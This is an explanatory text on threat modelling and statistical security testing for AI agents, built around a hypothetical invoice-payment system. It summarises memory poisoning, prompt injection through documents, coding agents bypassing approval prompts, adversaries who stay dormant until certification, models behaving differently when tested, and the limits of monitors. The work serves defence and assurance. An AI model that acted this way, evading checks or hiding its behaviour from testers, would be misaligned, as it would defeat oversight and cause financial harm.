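A rule can protect an agent only against a risk that somebody has thought of. Threat modelling is the usual way to look for risks before an attack or accident reveals them. A threat model records what a system has to protect (its assets), who or what could cause harm (the actors), where data or control passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust (the trust boundaries), and the paths from an actor to an asset.

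The invoice company's assets include its money, the supplier register and suppliers' bank details. The actors include fraudsters, suppliers, staff and the firms that provide its tools. One trust boundary lies where an email reaches the reading agent, and another lies between the payment agent and the bank queue. A path to harm might lead from an emailed invoice through the reading agent to the register, and then to a payment.

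Many analysts start with STRIDE, a method from Microsoft. At each boundary, they ask whether someone could pose as somebody else, tamper with data, deny having done something, see private information, disable the system or gain unauthorised privileges. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but finds that it and five other established methods do not adequately address agents' unpredictable decisions or how agents affect one another.

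### What agents add

An attacker who plants false entries in an agent's memory can keep influencing the agent after the task has ended. *Securing Agentic AI* cites an attack called AgentPoison, in which false entries making up less than 0.1% of an agent's memory corrupted what it later retrieved, while its behaviour otherwise looked normal. A threat model should therefore list everyone who can influence each memory store. For the reading agent, that includes anyone who can send the company an invoice.

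Analysts have to consider an agent's tool permissions in combination. A conventional diagram shows the routes that engineers built between the parts of a system. An agent changes its plans, so its diagram should show every route its permissions allow, including ones nobody expects it to take. If a payment agent has access to bank details and can send email, the diagram should show a possible leak, even if the agent's normal work never connects the two.

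Delegation can obscure who made a request. *Securing Agentic AI* reports that A2A, the agent-to-agent protocol, does not pass the original requester's identity along a chain of agents, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, give the example of several agents that respond to security incidents. One of them approves drastic steps, such as disconnecting a computer. An attacker who impersonates that agent gets past the last check, even if every other agent is sound.

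Harm can also occur without an attacker. In the same example, one agent might summarise a log wrongly, and the others might repeat the summary until it looks like a consensus. A threat model that starts by identifying who would want to cause harm will miss such failures.

### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published Huang's six-step MAESTRO method in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the language model, data (including memory), the software framework for building agents, the servers underneath, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and applications. The security and compliance layer applies to all the others.

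1. Analysts sort the system's parts into the layers and record each agent's abilities, goals and interactions.
2. They go through a list of threats for each layer and adapt it to their system. At the data layer, the invoice company would consider how someone could tamper with the register.
3. They look for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server, plants false data in an agent's store and so corrupts the next version of the model.
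4. They rate the likelihood and impact of each threat.
5. They choose mitigations for the most important ones.
6. They put the mitigations in place, watch for new threats and update the model as the system changes.

MAESTRO's coverage of evaluation is especially useful for assurance because Huang lists attacks on the evidence itself, such as biased test cases, poisoned monitoring data and tampered monitoring tools. A company that relies on test results and logs should include them among the assets in its threat model.

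The third step matters most for agents but comes with less guidance. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat, such as supply-chain attacks and leaks from one layer through another, but gives no systematic way to search for them. The seven layers form 21 pairs, and a threat can involve more than two layers, as the example above does.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers. The accompanying *AI Agents* (2026) groups them into three domains, which broadly cover the agent's knowledge, actions and governance.

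### OWASP's threat list and Top 10

OWASP's guide to agentic threats and mitigations contains a reference architecture, a threat model, a "taxonomy navigator", mitigation strategies and worked examples. An analyst can compare a system with the reference architecture, use the navigator to find the threats that apply, and then select mitigations. The guide's fifteen categories of threat cover an agent's reasoning, memory, tools and identity, as well as human oversight of the agent and its interactions with other agents.

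The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list for setting priorities. OWASP (2025) announced it in December and credited hundreds of contributors. Its review board included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute.

OWASP also has a project for scoring the severity of agents' vulnerabilities, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It has its own list of ten core risks, ranked by experts' judgement of their severity, from misuse of tools at the top to manipulation of an agent's goals at the bottom. The Top 10 starts with attackers hijacking an agent's goal, much the same threat that AIVSS ranks last. The scoring document includes a table that matches the two lists, but a company with time for only three or four risks would choose differently depending on which list it used.

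Other people have added to the fifteen categories. *Threat Taxonomy* numbers its threats up to T47, with two numbers held in reserve, and adds a set of "blindspot" threats that it says the others missed. A longer list reduces the chance of overlooking something, but it takes longer to work through and doesn't show which threats matter in a particular system.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

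In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which starts from what an agent can do. The framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They chose capabilities over tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. They argue that MAESTRO and OWASP's guide are too complex for developers without security training.

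1. A development team lists the system's elements. There are four components (model, tools, instructions and memory), three aspects of design (architecture, access controls and monitoring) and thirteen possible capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions.
2. The team looks up the risks attached to those elements in a register. Every risk has a failure mode: the agent fails, someone manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Only manipulation requires an attacker.
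3. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. It sets aside risks that fall below the organisation's thresholds.
5. It applies the recommended controls to the remaining risks. Some controls are compulsory, some are standard, and some are for high-risk systems only.
6. It judges whether the risk that remains is acceptable.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. A research assistant has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 meet the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. An agent that builds web applications has 48, of which 25 meet the thresholds, partly because its owner has set a lower threshold for likelihood.

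The table shows how five risks from the register apply to the invoice system. The scores are illustrative. The company keeps a risk only if it scores at least 3 on both scales.

| Risk | How it could happen | Failure mode | Impact | Likelihood | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | A fraudster's invoice leads the reading agent to note that a supplier needs no order number | Manipulation | 4 | 3 | Yes |
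| Cascading errors | The reading agent misreads an order number and the other agents rely on it | Agent failure | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Incorrect delegation | The reading agent sends an invoice straight to the payment agent, without a check | Agent failure | 4 | 2 | No |
| Unauthorised transactions | Two payments together exceed the approved amount of an order | Agent failure | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Leaked credentials | A faulty tool writes the password for the bank queue into a log | Tool malfunction | 5 | 2 | No |

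The two thresholds remove leaked credentials, the most damaging risk in the table. In a comparison of frameworks, Khoo and colleagues instead describe the threshold as impact multiplied by likelihood. With a cut-off of 9 (3 × 3), the leaked credentials would stay on the list because they score 10. A company using the framework would be safer keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

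### How the procedures treat non-determinism

Some threat lists include non-determinism. Nguyen and colleagues made it one of the nine categories in their 193-item list, and NIST-hosted slides on OWASP's agentic work include it with hallucinations among the risks. Listing it ensures that analysts discuss it, but it is an odd entry because variation is a property of the agent that makes every other threat harder to rule out.

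MAESTRO relies mostly on testing and monitoring to deal with unpredictable agent behaviour. Huang criticises older methods for failing to model unpredictable agents, but MAESTRO does not list unpredictability as a threat at any of its layers. The recommended mitigations include simulated attacks, monitoring while the agent runs, and formal verification.

In ARC, unreliable behaviour counts as agent failure, and its frequency should affect the likelihood score. A non-deterministic agent's failure can be hard to reproduce and still happen often. If the reading agent misreads one invoice in 500, an engineer may rerun the file repeatedly without seeing the error, but a company with 5,000 invoices a month will have about ten errors. ARC's scoring advice can therefore mislead. Khoo and colleagues suggest considering how easily someone could replicate an attack, and they took a point off the likelihood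 of an agent deleting a database because such failures are relatively rare and hard to reproduce. The likelihood score should reflect the failure rate multiplied by the volume of work.

AIVSS uses non-determinism to raise a severity score. Its version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on 19 March, starts from a vulnerability's score under CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. An analyst then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. Non-determinism is one of them, along with features such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. The final score comes from two formulas:

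uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

score = (B + uplift) × M

B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak mitigations or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the ratings add up to 6.5, which raises the result to 7.1, or "high". If the analyst had rated non-determinism 0 instead of 1, the result would have been 6.3, or "medium". In another example, an attacker misuses an agent's tools. The CVSS score is already 9.4, and the result rounds to 9.9 with or without non-determinism. Non-determinism can add at most one point, and it adds less when the CVSS score is higher.

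The rating scale is also questionable. It gives 0 to an agent that follows fixed rules or uses a fixed random seed, but a fixed seed does not remove all variation, and repeatable behaviour is not necessarily secure.

Mitigations affect the score much more than non-determinism does. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, so even the worst possible flaw scores 6.7, which is "medium". Strong mitigations must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions, but the definition doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. Scorers therefore have to assume that the mitigations work reliably, which is what assurance is supposed to establish. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it with data from real deployments.

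When the scoring system gives a minor flaw a high score because of the agent's features, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, before working on the flaw itself.

### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on real agent products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and several coding agents, and identified which established security principles each one violated. The counts below are based on their written accounts of the attacks.

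| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data goes only where it should, and untrusted data does not control sensitive actions | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the access it needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every access | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the parts that enforce security | 3 |
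| Allowance for human weakness | Security does not depend on a person (or here an agent) seeing through a deception | 1 |

In all eleven cases, the attacker's text reached the agent in something it was reading, such as a web page, message or file. At least eight exposed private data or credentials. The most important boundaries in a threat model are therefore where outside text enters and where data can leave.

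In several cases, the product's safeguard had a gap. One coding agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted one that could also send data out. Another could edit the settings that determined which commands needed approval. The invoice company would create a similar weakness if it let the reading agent edit the register the lookup program relies on. A third attack worked only where a developer had switched off the confirmation prompts.

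Christodorescu and colleagues suggest defences for each attack but expect most of them to be incomplete. Nobody can list every safe web address, for example, and the right permissions for an agent depend on its task. They also advise against asking the user to approve every page an agent visits, because users may lack the patience or expertise to judge each one.

The eleven attacks were chosen to illustrate a variety of vulnerabilities, so the counts do not show how common each violation is. The attacks also provide no evidence about accidental failures or mismatched updates, which can happen without an attacker.

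### Threat lists written by AI

A language model can quickly suggest threats for every part of a system, including parts that a tired analyst would skip. It can also write a convincing sentence about a threat that makes no sense. ARC's twenty elements, three failure modes and nine kinds of hazard make 540 combinations, and a model could describe all of them. Khoo and colleagues warn that some combinations are meaningless, such as a tool malfunction in an agent's instructions. They suggest keeping only risks supported by research or an industry case.

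A model drafted the list by Nguyen and colleagues, and one person reviewed it. The list had no such filter, and the result was broad but repetitive. Duplicates waste time and can also mislead readers, because if five entries describe one fault, a single fix appears to deal with five threats.

Requiring published evidence excludes attacks that nobody has seen yet. To avoid excluding them all, the invoice company could keep two lists, one of threats with published evidence and one of threats that only a model has suggested. Threats on the first list would go straight into the company's plans. For each threat on the second, an engineer would either describe a specific path the attack could take through the company's own system or delete the threat.

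### Whether threat modelling finds real faults

A good test of these procedures would give several teams the same agent system with planted faults, then count the faults each team found and the false ones it reported. Khoo and colleagues report that neither ARC nor OWASP's threat list had been formally evaluated when they wrote. They leave it to future work to test whether the register's risks and controls are right.

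The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* applies MAESTRO to communication between agents. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in a different paper also called *Securing Agentic AI*, used it on a prototype agent that monitors networks. These applications show that people can carry out the procedure, but finding out what it misses would require comparing its results with those of a second method or with a known set of faults.

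Agreement between analysts needs testing too. Christodorescu and colleagues' written account of an attack on the code editor Cursor lists four violated principles, while their summary table marks two. If one team can classify an attack in two ways within the same paper, separate teams will probably differ more. A study would also have to correct for chance agreement, which inflates simple percentages. If two analysts each picked 10 of the research assistant's 38 risks at random, they would still agree on about 61% of the risks, mostly because both had left the same ones out.

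Any such study would assess a threat model as it stood on the day a team wrote it, and many teams may not have one. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, report from conversations with security teams that agents are already in production without threat models. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits how quickly agents change. Khoo and colleagues recommend reviewing the risk register on a regular schedule. For the invoice company, a review after every new tool, model or permission would be safer, because any of these can immediately open a new path to its money.

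## Testing agents over repeated trials

A threat model lists what could go wrong, but its likelihood scores are mostly guesses. Testers can replace those guesses with measurements by running an agent many times and counting the failures. Most of the statistical methods they need are old and simple. The most common mistake is to overestimate how strongly a series of trials without failures shows that an agent is secure.

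### Attack success rate and pass^k

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If the invoice company's security manager sends the reading agent 200 invoices with hidden instructions and the agent follows the instructions in 10 of them, the rate is 5%. That average could mean every invoice has a 5% chance of working, or that 10 always work and the rest never do. The difference matters if a fraudster can send the same invoice again.

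A second measure, pass^k, is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, pass^k is pᵏ. For example, an agent that handles an invoice correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of handling it correctly eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

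C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, there are 125,970 possible groups of eight, and 43,758 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 35%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the common shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives too high an answer on average, because it in effect counts some runs more than once. With the observed 90%, the shortcut gives 43%. The proper formula's estimate can seem too low on a single test, but it is right on average. If the true success rate is 90%, some tests will produce 19 successes (an estimate of 60%) or 20 (100%), and over many tests the estimates average 43%, the correct value.

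Another measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where someone can check several answers and keep the best. It also suits measuring the risk of fraud, because a fraudster needs only one attempt to succeed. It does not suit measuring how reliably an agent makes payments, because a correct second attempt does not bring back money sent to the wrong account. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The training clearly raised its success on single attempts, but when each version had five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

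When tasks differ in difficulty, testers should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always reads typed invoices correctly and reads scanned ones correctly 80% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, its average success rate is 90%, but its average pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% for typed invoices and 17% for scanned ones.

### Repeated security tests in DUMA-Bench

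*DUMA-Bench*, a benchmark published by Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues in September 2026, applies both measures to security. Each of its 35 tasks places an agent in a simulated workplace with tools and a security policy, and most also contain misleading or hostile material. A run passes only if every security check holds at the end. In one task, a program reads the refund log and fails the run if the agent paid a refund without verifying the customer's identity. Nine tasks also use a language model to judge whether the agent's replies disclosed protected information or otherwise broke the policy.

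The study tested 14 models, first with the agent working alone and then with a second language model playing a user who talked to the agent as it worked. The attack success rate was 26.9% for agents working alone and 41.1% with the simulated user. The change varied widely by task and model. In tasks about marketing emails, the rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5%, while in tasks with poisoned emails in a mailbox it fell slightly, from 61.0% to 57.9%. The rate for GPT-5 rose from 25.7% to 64.7%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 5.0% to 8.6%.

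Most of these models are now a year or more old, so the comparison between settings is more useful than the rates. A company that tests its agent without users could badly underestimate the risk. Adding the user changed several things at once, so the design cannot show which part of the interaction caused the increase.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also calculated pass^k for a smaller group of models working with the simulated user. The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, shows what pass^k would be if every run of every task had the same 72.2% chance of passing.

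| Runs in a row (k) | pass^k in DUMA-Bench | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 19.6% |

The real scores fall much more slowly, so most of the failures must come from tasks that a given model fails nearly every time. A few runs will expose these weaknesses, but tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails need many runs.

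The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of runs that did not pass. A few tasks are legitimate requests, such as a verified customer asking for a refund, so a failure on one of these also counts as a successful attack. The number of runs is unclear. Five runs of 35 tasks on 14 models would make 2,450 in each setting, but the published total is 1,960.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the security manager sends 20 invoices with hidden instructions and the reading agent ignores them all. If the agent follows such instructions with probability p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. At p = 16.8%, that chance is 2.5%. The two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, therefore has an upper limit of 16.8%. A one-sided limit allows the whole 5% at the upper end and is 13.9%, so a test report should state which kind it uses. *Limits of Statistical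 Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) used 16.8% as the reference rate for a simulated banking agent after 20 runs without a violation.

Some organisations let an agent act alone once people have approved its work a set number of times. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean approvals are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%, by the one-sided limit. The approvals also measure how the agent behaves under review, while the organisation needs to know how it will behave without it. Even a low failure rate per action can add up. If an agent fails in 0.5% of actions, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

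Rare faults take far more trials to detect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many independent trials give a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once. The last column shows how often a test of 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, would miss the fault.

| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 520 trials miss it |
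|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur disputes the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean record can be strong evidence about common faults. Suppose the manager wants to know if an agent's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 trials without a failure reduces the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3. One failure in the 520 trials would raise them by a factor of about 1.5, so for rare faults a single failure is more informative than a clean record.

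Testers need to run more trials when failures appear. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5%. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Testers should fix the number of trials and the rule for passing before they start. If they discard every test that contains a failure and begin again, they will eventually get 45 consecutive trials without a failure from almost any agent.

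A clean record is also worthless if the attacks could not have found the fault. Kaur recommends trying them on a known vulnerable system as a positive control. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails against the invoice system, the odds that the system is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of sound systems, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of only about 7.6. An attack success rate alone does not distinguish these two cases.

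When an agent fails every test of a task with several stages, how much assurance that record provides depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10 attempts.

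The same reasoning applies to an attacker who needs several steps. If the attacker can leave notes in an agent's memory, they keep some progress after each failure, so tests that start with an empty memory will make the system look safer than it is. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Testing the stages separately doesn't check that assumption.

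### Runs that are not independent

All these figures assume independent trials. An agent that takes 50 steps to process an invoice has completed one trial, not 50, because an early mistake can carry through all the later steps. Kaur applies the same rule to human testers. An expert who tries a hundred attacks on a system, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

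Repeated runs of the same task are separate trials of that task, but they add little information about other tasks. Suppose the invoice company runs 50 invoices 20 times each. The 1,000 runs are worth less than 1,000 different invoices, because some invoices are harder than others. Statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per invoice. The correlation ρ between outcomes for the same invoice is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes for different invoices, and 1 if they are always identical. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. Kaur uses the same correction for benchmarks that contain many prompts written from one template.

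Milletarì and Kundu show how misleading the larger number can be. They simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks and found an average success rate of 48%. If all 400 runs counted as independent, the standard error (a measure of how far the average is likely to be from the truth) would be 2.5 percentage points. It was actually 7.3 points. With M tasks and N runs of each, the square of the standard error is

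τ²/M + q/(M × N)

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p) over them. Extra runs shrink only the second term. However often the company reruns its 50 invoices, it will remain uncertain about the invoices it has not tried.

With money for 1,000 runs, the company would get the best estimate of the agent's overall failure rate by testing 1,000 different invoices once each. That would not show which invoices the agent handles inconsistently, so repeating some tests is still worthwhile. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) calculates how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result, the variance and the frequency of critical failures alongside the average.

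Published results often omit the details that readers need to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report does not give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total.

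A test also provides no evidence about inputs unlike those it contained. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The comparison covers only ordinary use because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how well the test prompts represent those attacks. The invoice company likewise can't say how well its tests represent real fraud if its own staff write the fraudulent invoices.

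### Errors made by automated judges

Counting failures requires deciding which runs failed. The invoice company can often do this with an ordinary program that compares the bank queue with the supplier register. But it may need a person or a language model to judge whether an email to a supplier revealed confidential information.

A judge's mistakes change the measured attack success rate in a predictable way:

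measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the true rate, s is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successful. The measured rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the recorded successes can be false alarms.

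*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for this. In the notation above, the true rate is (measured rate − f) / (s − f). To find s and f, people have to label a sample of runs by hand, and the confidence interval for the true rate must allow for the limited size of that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one set of error rates for several models without justification, because a judge may make different mistakes on each.

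Changing the judge that scores attacks can reverse which of two models appears more secure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored as successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that a judge from another model family ranked the agents identically but gave scores about 11.5 points higher, so a pass mark set with one judge does not carry over to another. Up to one in six verdicts also changed between identical runs of the same judge. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, so repeating the judgement made little difference to overall scores. They would matter more to a company that blocks a release because of a single failed run.

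Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that a single verdict from a variable judge gave attack success rates 12 to 24 points higher than a rule requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. They call the difference an overstatement, but the stricter rule is biased towards understating attack success. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time would give ten correct verdicts in a row only 60% of the time.

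The test software can also introduce errors. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes four defects, most of which made agents look riskier or less useful than they were. It recommends test records that prevent an attack from being scored unless the malicious text reached the agent. It also examines a language model used as a guard on tool calls. In 367 decisions, the guard blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the only attack. One attack is far too few to estimate the guard's miss rate, but the false-alarm rate is better established.

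### The cost of certification

Certification here means a formal decision, based on test results, that an agent meets a stated standard. It takes the fewest trials when the agent is far better than the standard or the alternatives, and many more when the difference is small.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (September 2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues tested a method for certifying the best response when an agent fails partway through a task. The system can retry the step, verify the result or replace the agent. They ran trials in which each option's success rate was known. When the best option's success rate was 40 percentage points above the next best, the method certified it 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per option and 97.9% with 128. When the gap was 6 percentage points, the method certified the best option less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per option.

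Their rule certifies an option only if its observed lead is greater than

2 × √(ln(2A/δ) / 2n)

where A is the number of options, δ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of runs per option. With three options and a 5% chance of error, the required lead is 27 points at 128 runs and 14 points at 512. It does not fall to 6 points until about 2,660 runs per option, or nearly 8,000 in all. The rule is cautious, and a sharper method would need fewer runs, but halving the margin would still roughly quadruple the number. Xu and colleagues also assume that runs are independent, and they acknowledge that real agents' outputs may not be.

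Testers sometimes check whether separate batches of runs agree on the best option instead of doing more runs. Xu and colleagues show that agreement is a poor substitute. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, batches with one run per option agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen option worked in only 1.4% of later runs. The batches agreed because all three options usually failed, which left them tied.

Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many trials. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials of each version. A vendor who claims that an update has halved the rate of a rare failure should therefore be able to point to several thousand trials.

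The right number of trials also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under Kaur's rule, the regulator should ask for 915 clean trials to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. To favour 0.005% over 0.01%, it should ask for 92,097.

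Singh gives a more extreme example from a simulation of cooperating robots, in which the reference rate of unsafe events was 45%. A test that could reliably distinguish this from 46% would need about 22,942 trials on average. Singh's tests were limited to 40 trials.

### Adversaries who wait for certification

Even a very large test covers only the period in which it runs. In October, Singh proved a limit on what certification can guarantee if observation stops afterwards. Carmakers have exploited the same gap between testing and use, with software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road.

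The proof concerns an adversary with continuing access to the system who can meet four conditions. Before certification, the adversary can stay inactive, so that everything the tester observes looks exactly as it would without an attack. The adversary can see when certification happens. Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. Under these conditions, the adversary can cause an expected number of excess failures of at least

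H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the number of later trials, such as tasks, that certification allows without inspection.
- v is the probability of a failure in each later trial when the adversary is active.
- p is the probability of a failure in each later trial without an attack.
- γ is the largest permitted chance that the test refuses to certify an unattacked system, so such a system passes with probability at least 1 − γ.

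Suppose certification lets the invoice agents process 1,000 invoices without inspection. The agents mishandle 1% of invoices normally and 10% when attacked, and an unattacked system passes the certification test at least 95% of the time. An adversary who waits until after certification to attack can then cause at least 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.01) × 0.95 = 85.5 extra failures on average.

Until certification, the attacked and unattacked systems look identical, so they pass equally often. After certification, each trial adds an average of v − p failures. The number of test runs does not appear in the formula, so a longer or cleverer test does not help unless it certifies fewer unattacked systems. A test that certifies nothing would prevent all the later failures but would be useless.

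Singh measured the effect with AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents that use tools. Singh ran 48 assessments, all of which ended in certification, then continued each one for four banking tasks with the adversary active and four with it inactive. The 192 active tasks produced 96 security violations, and the 191 inactive tasks that finished produced none. Counting the one unfinished task as a violation, Singh estimated 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. The gap can therefore be large in practice, but the experiment did not measure how often real adversaries have the access and patience assumed in the proof.

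Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Kaur notes that a clean result is worth less if this changes how a model behaves.

The invoice company can avoid Singh's limit by making one of its conditions false. It could remove the adversary's access, continue inspecting the agents or keep the power to stop them. It could also reduce v with controls outside the model. If the lookup program blocks every payment to an unregistered account, v is zero for that kind of failure, however long the adversary waits.

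### Monitoring after release

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system must be monitored after release as well as evaluated before it, because its good properties may not last. A monitor turns each completed task into a number and raises an alarm when the sequence of numbers appears to have changed.

Singh's monitor starts with a score of 1. After each task, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at various higher failure rates than at a reference rate, and the average of these ratios becomes the new score. Failures raise the score and clean tasks lower it. The system stops permanently when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%. If the true failure rate is no higher than the reference rate, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however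 often the monitor checks.

Singh tested the monitor on 48 runs of 24 tasks each, against an adversary who knew the rule and could see the current score. Without monitoring, agents averaged 12.00 violations per run. Monitoring reduced this to 3.81, but much of the reduction came from doing less work, because the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs early and agents carried out an average of only 12.21 tasks. The violation rate per task carried out fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

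The guarantee covers only failures above the reference rate. Without monitoring, the excess failures an adversary can cause grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but with this monitor they grow roughly with the square root of that number. If the reference rate is 16.8% and α is 5%, Singh's formula limits the excess to about 22 failures in 100 tasks and 260 in 10,000. But the monitor also allows failures at the reference rate, which would add another 1,680 in those 10,000 tasks. A company that bases its reference rate on only 20 clean runs therefore gets a very lenient monitor. An alarm also comes after the failures that trigger it, which may be too late if they involved bank transfers.

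A poorly designed monitor can produce so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined a common way to check whether an automated judge still agrees with people. Each time a new result arrives, the software runs a standard significance test on the most recent results. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests continue. False alarms occurred in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

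Even a genuine alarm may reflect a change in the judge rather than in the agents. If the company that provides the judge updates it, the invoice agents' scores can drop even though their work is as good as before. Li's remedy is to have the current judge rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Because the examples and the human scores never change, any shift in the judge's scores must come from a change in the judge.

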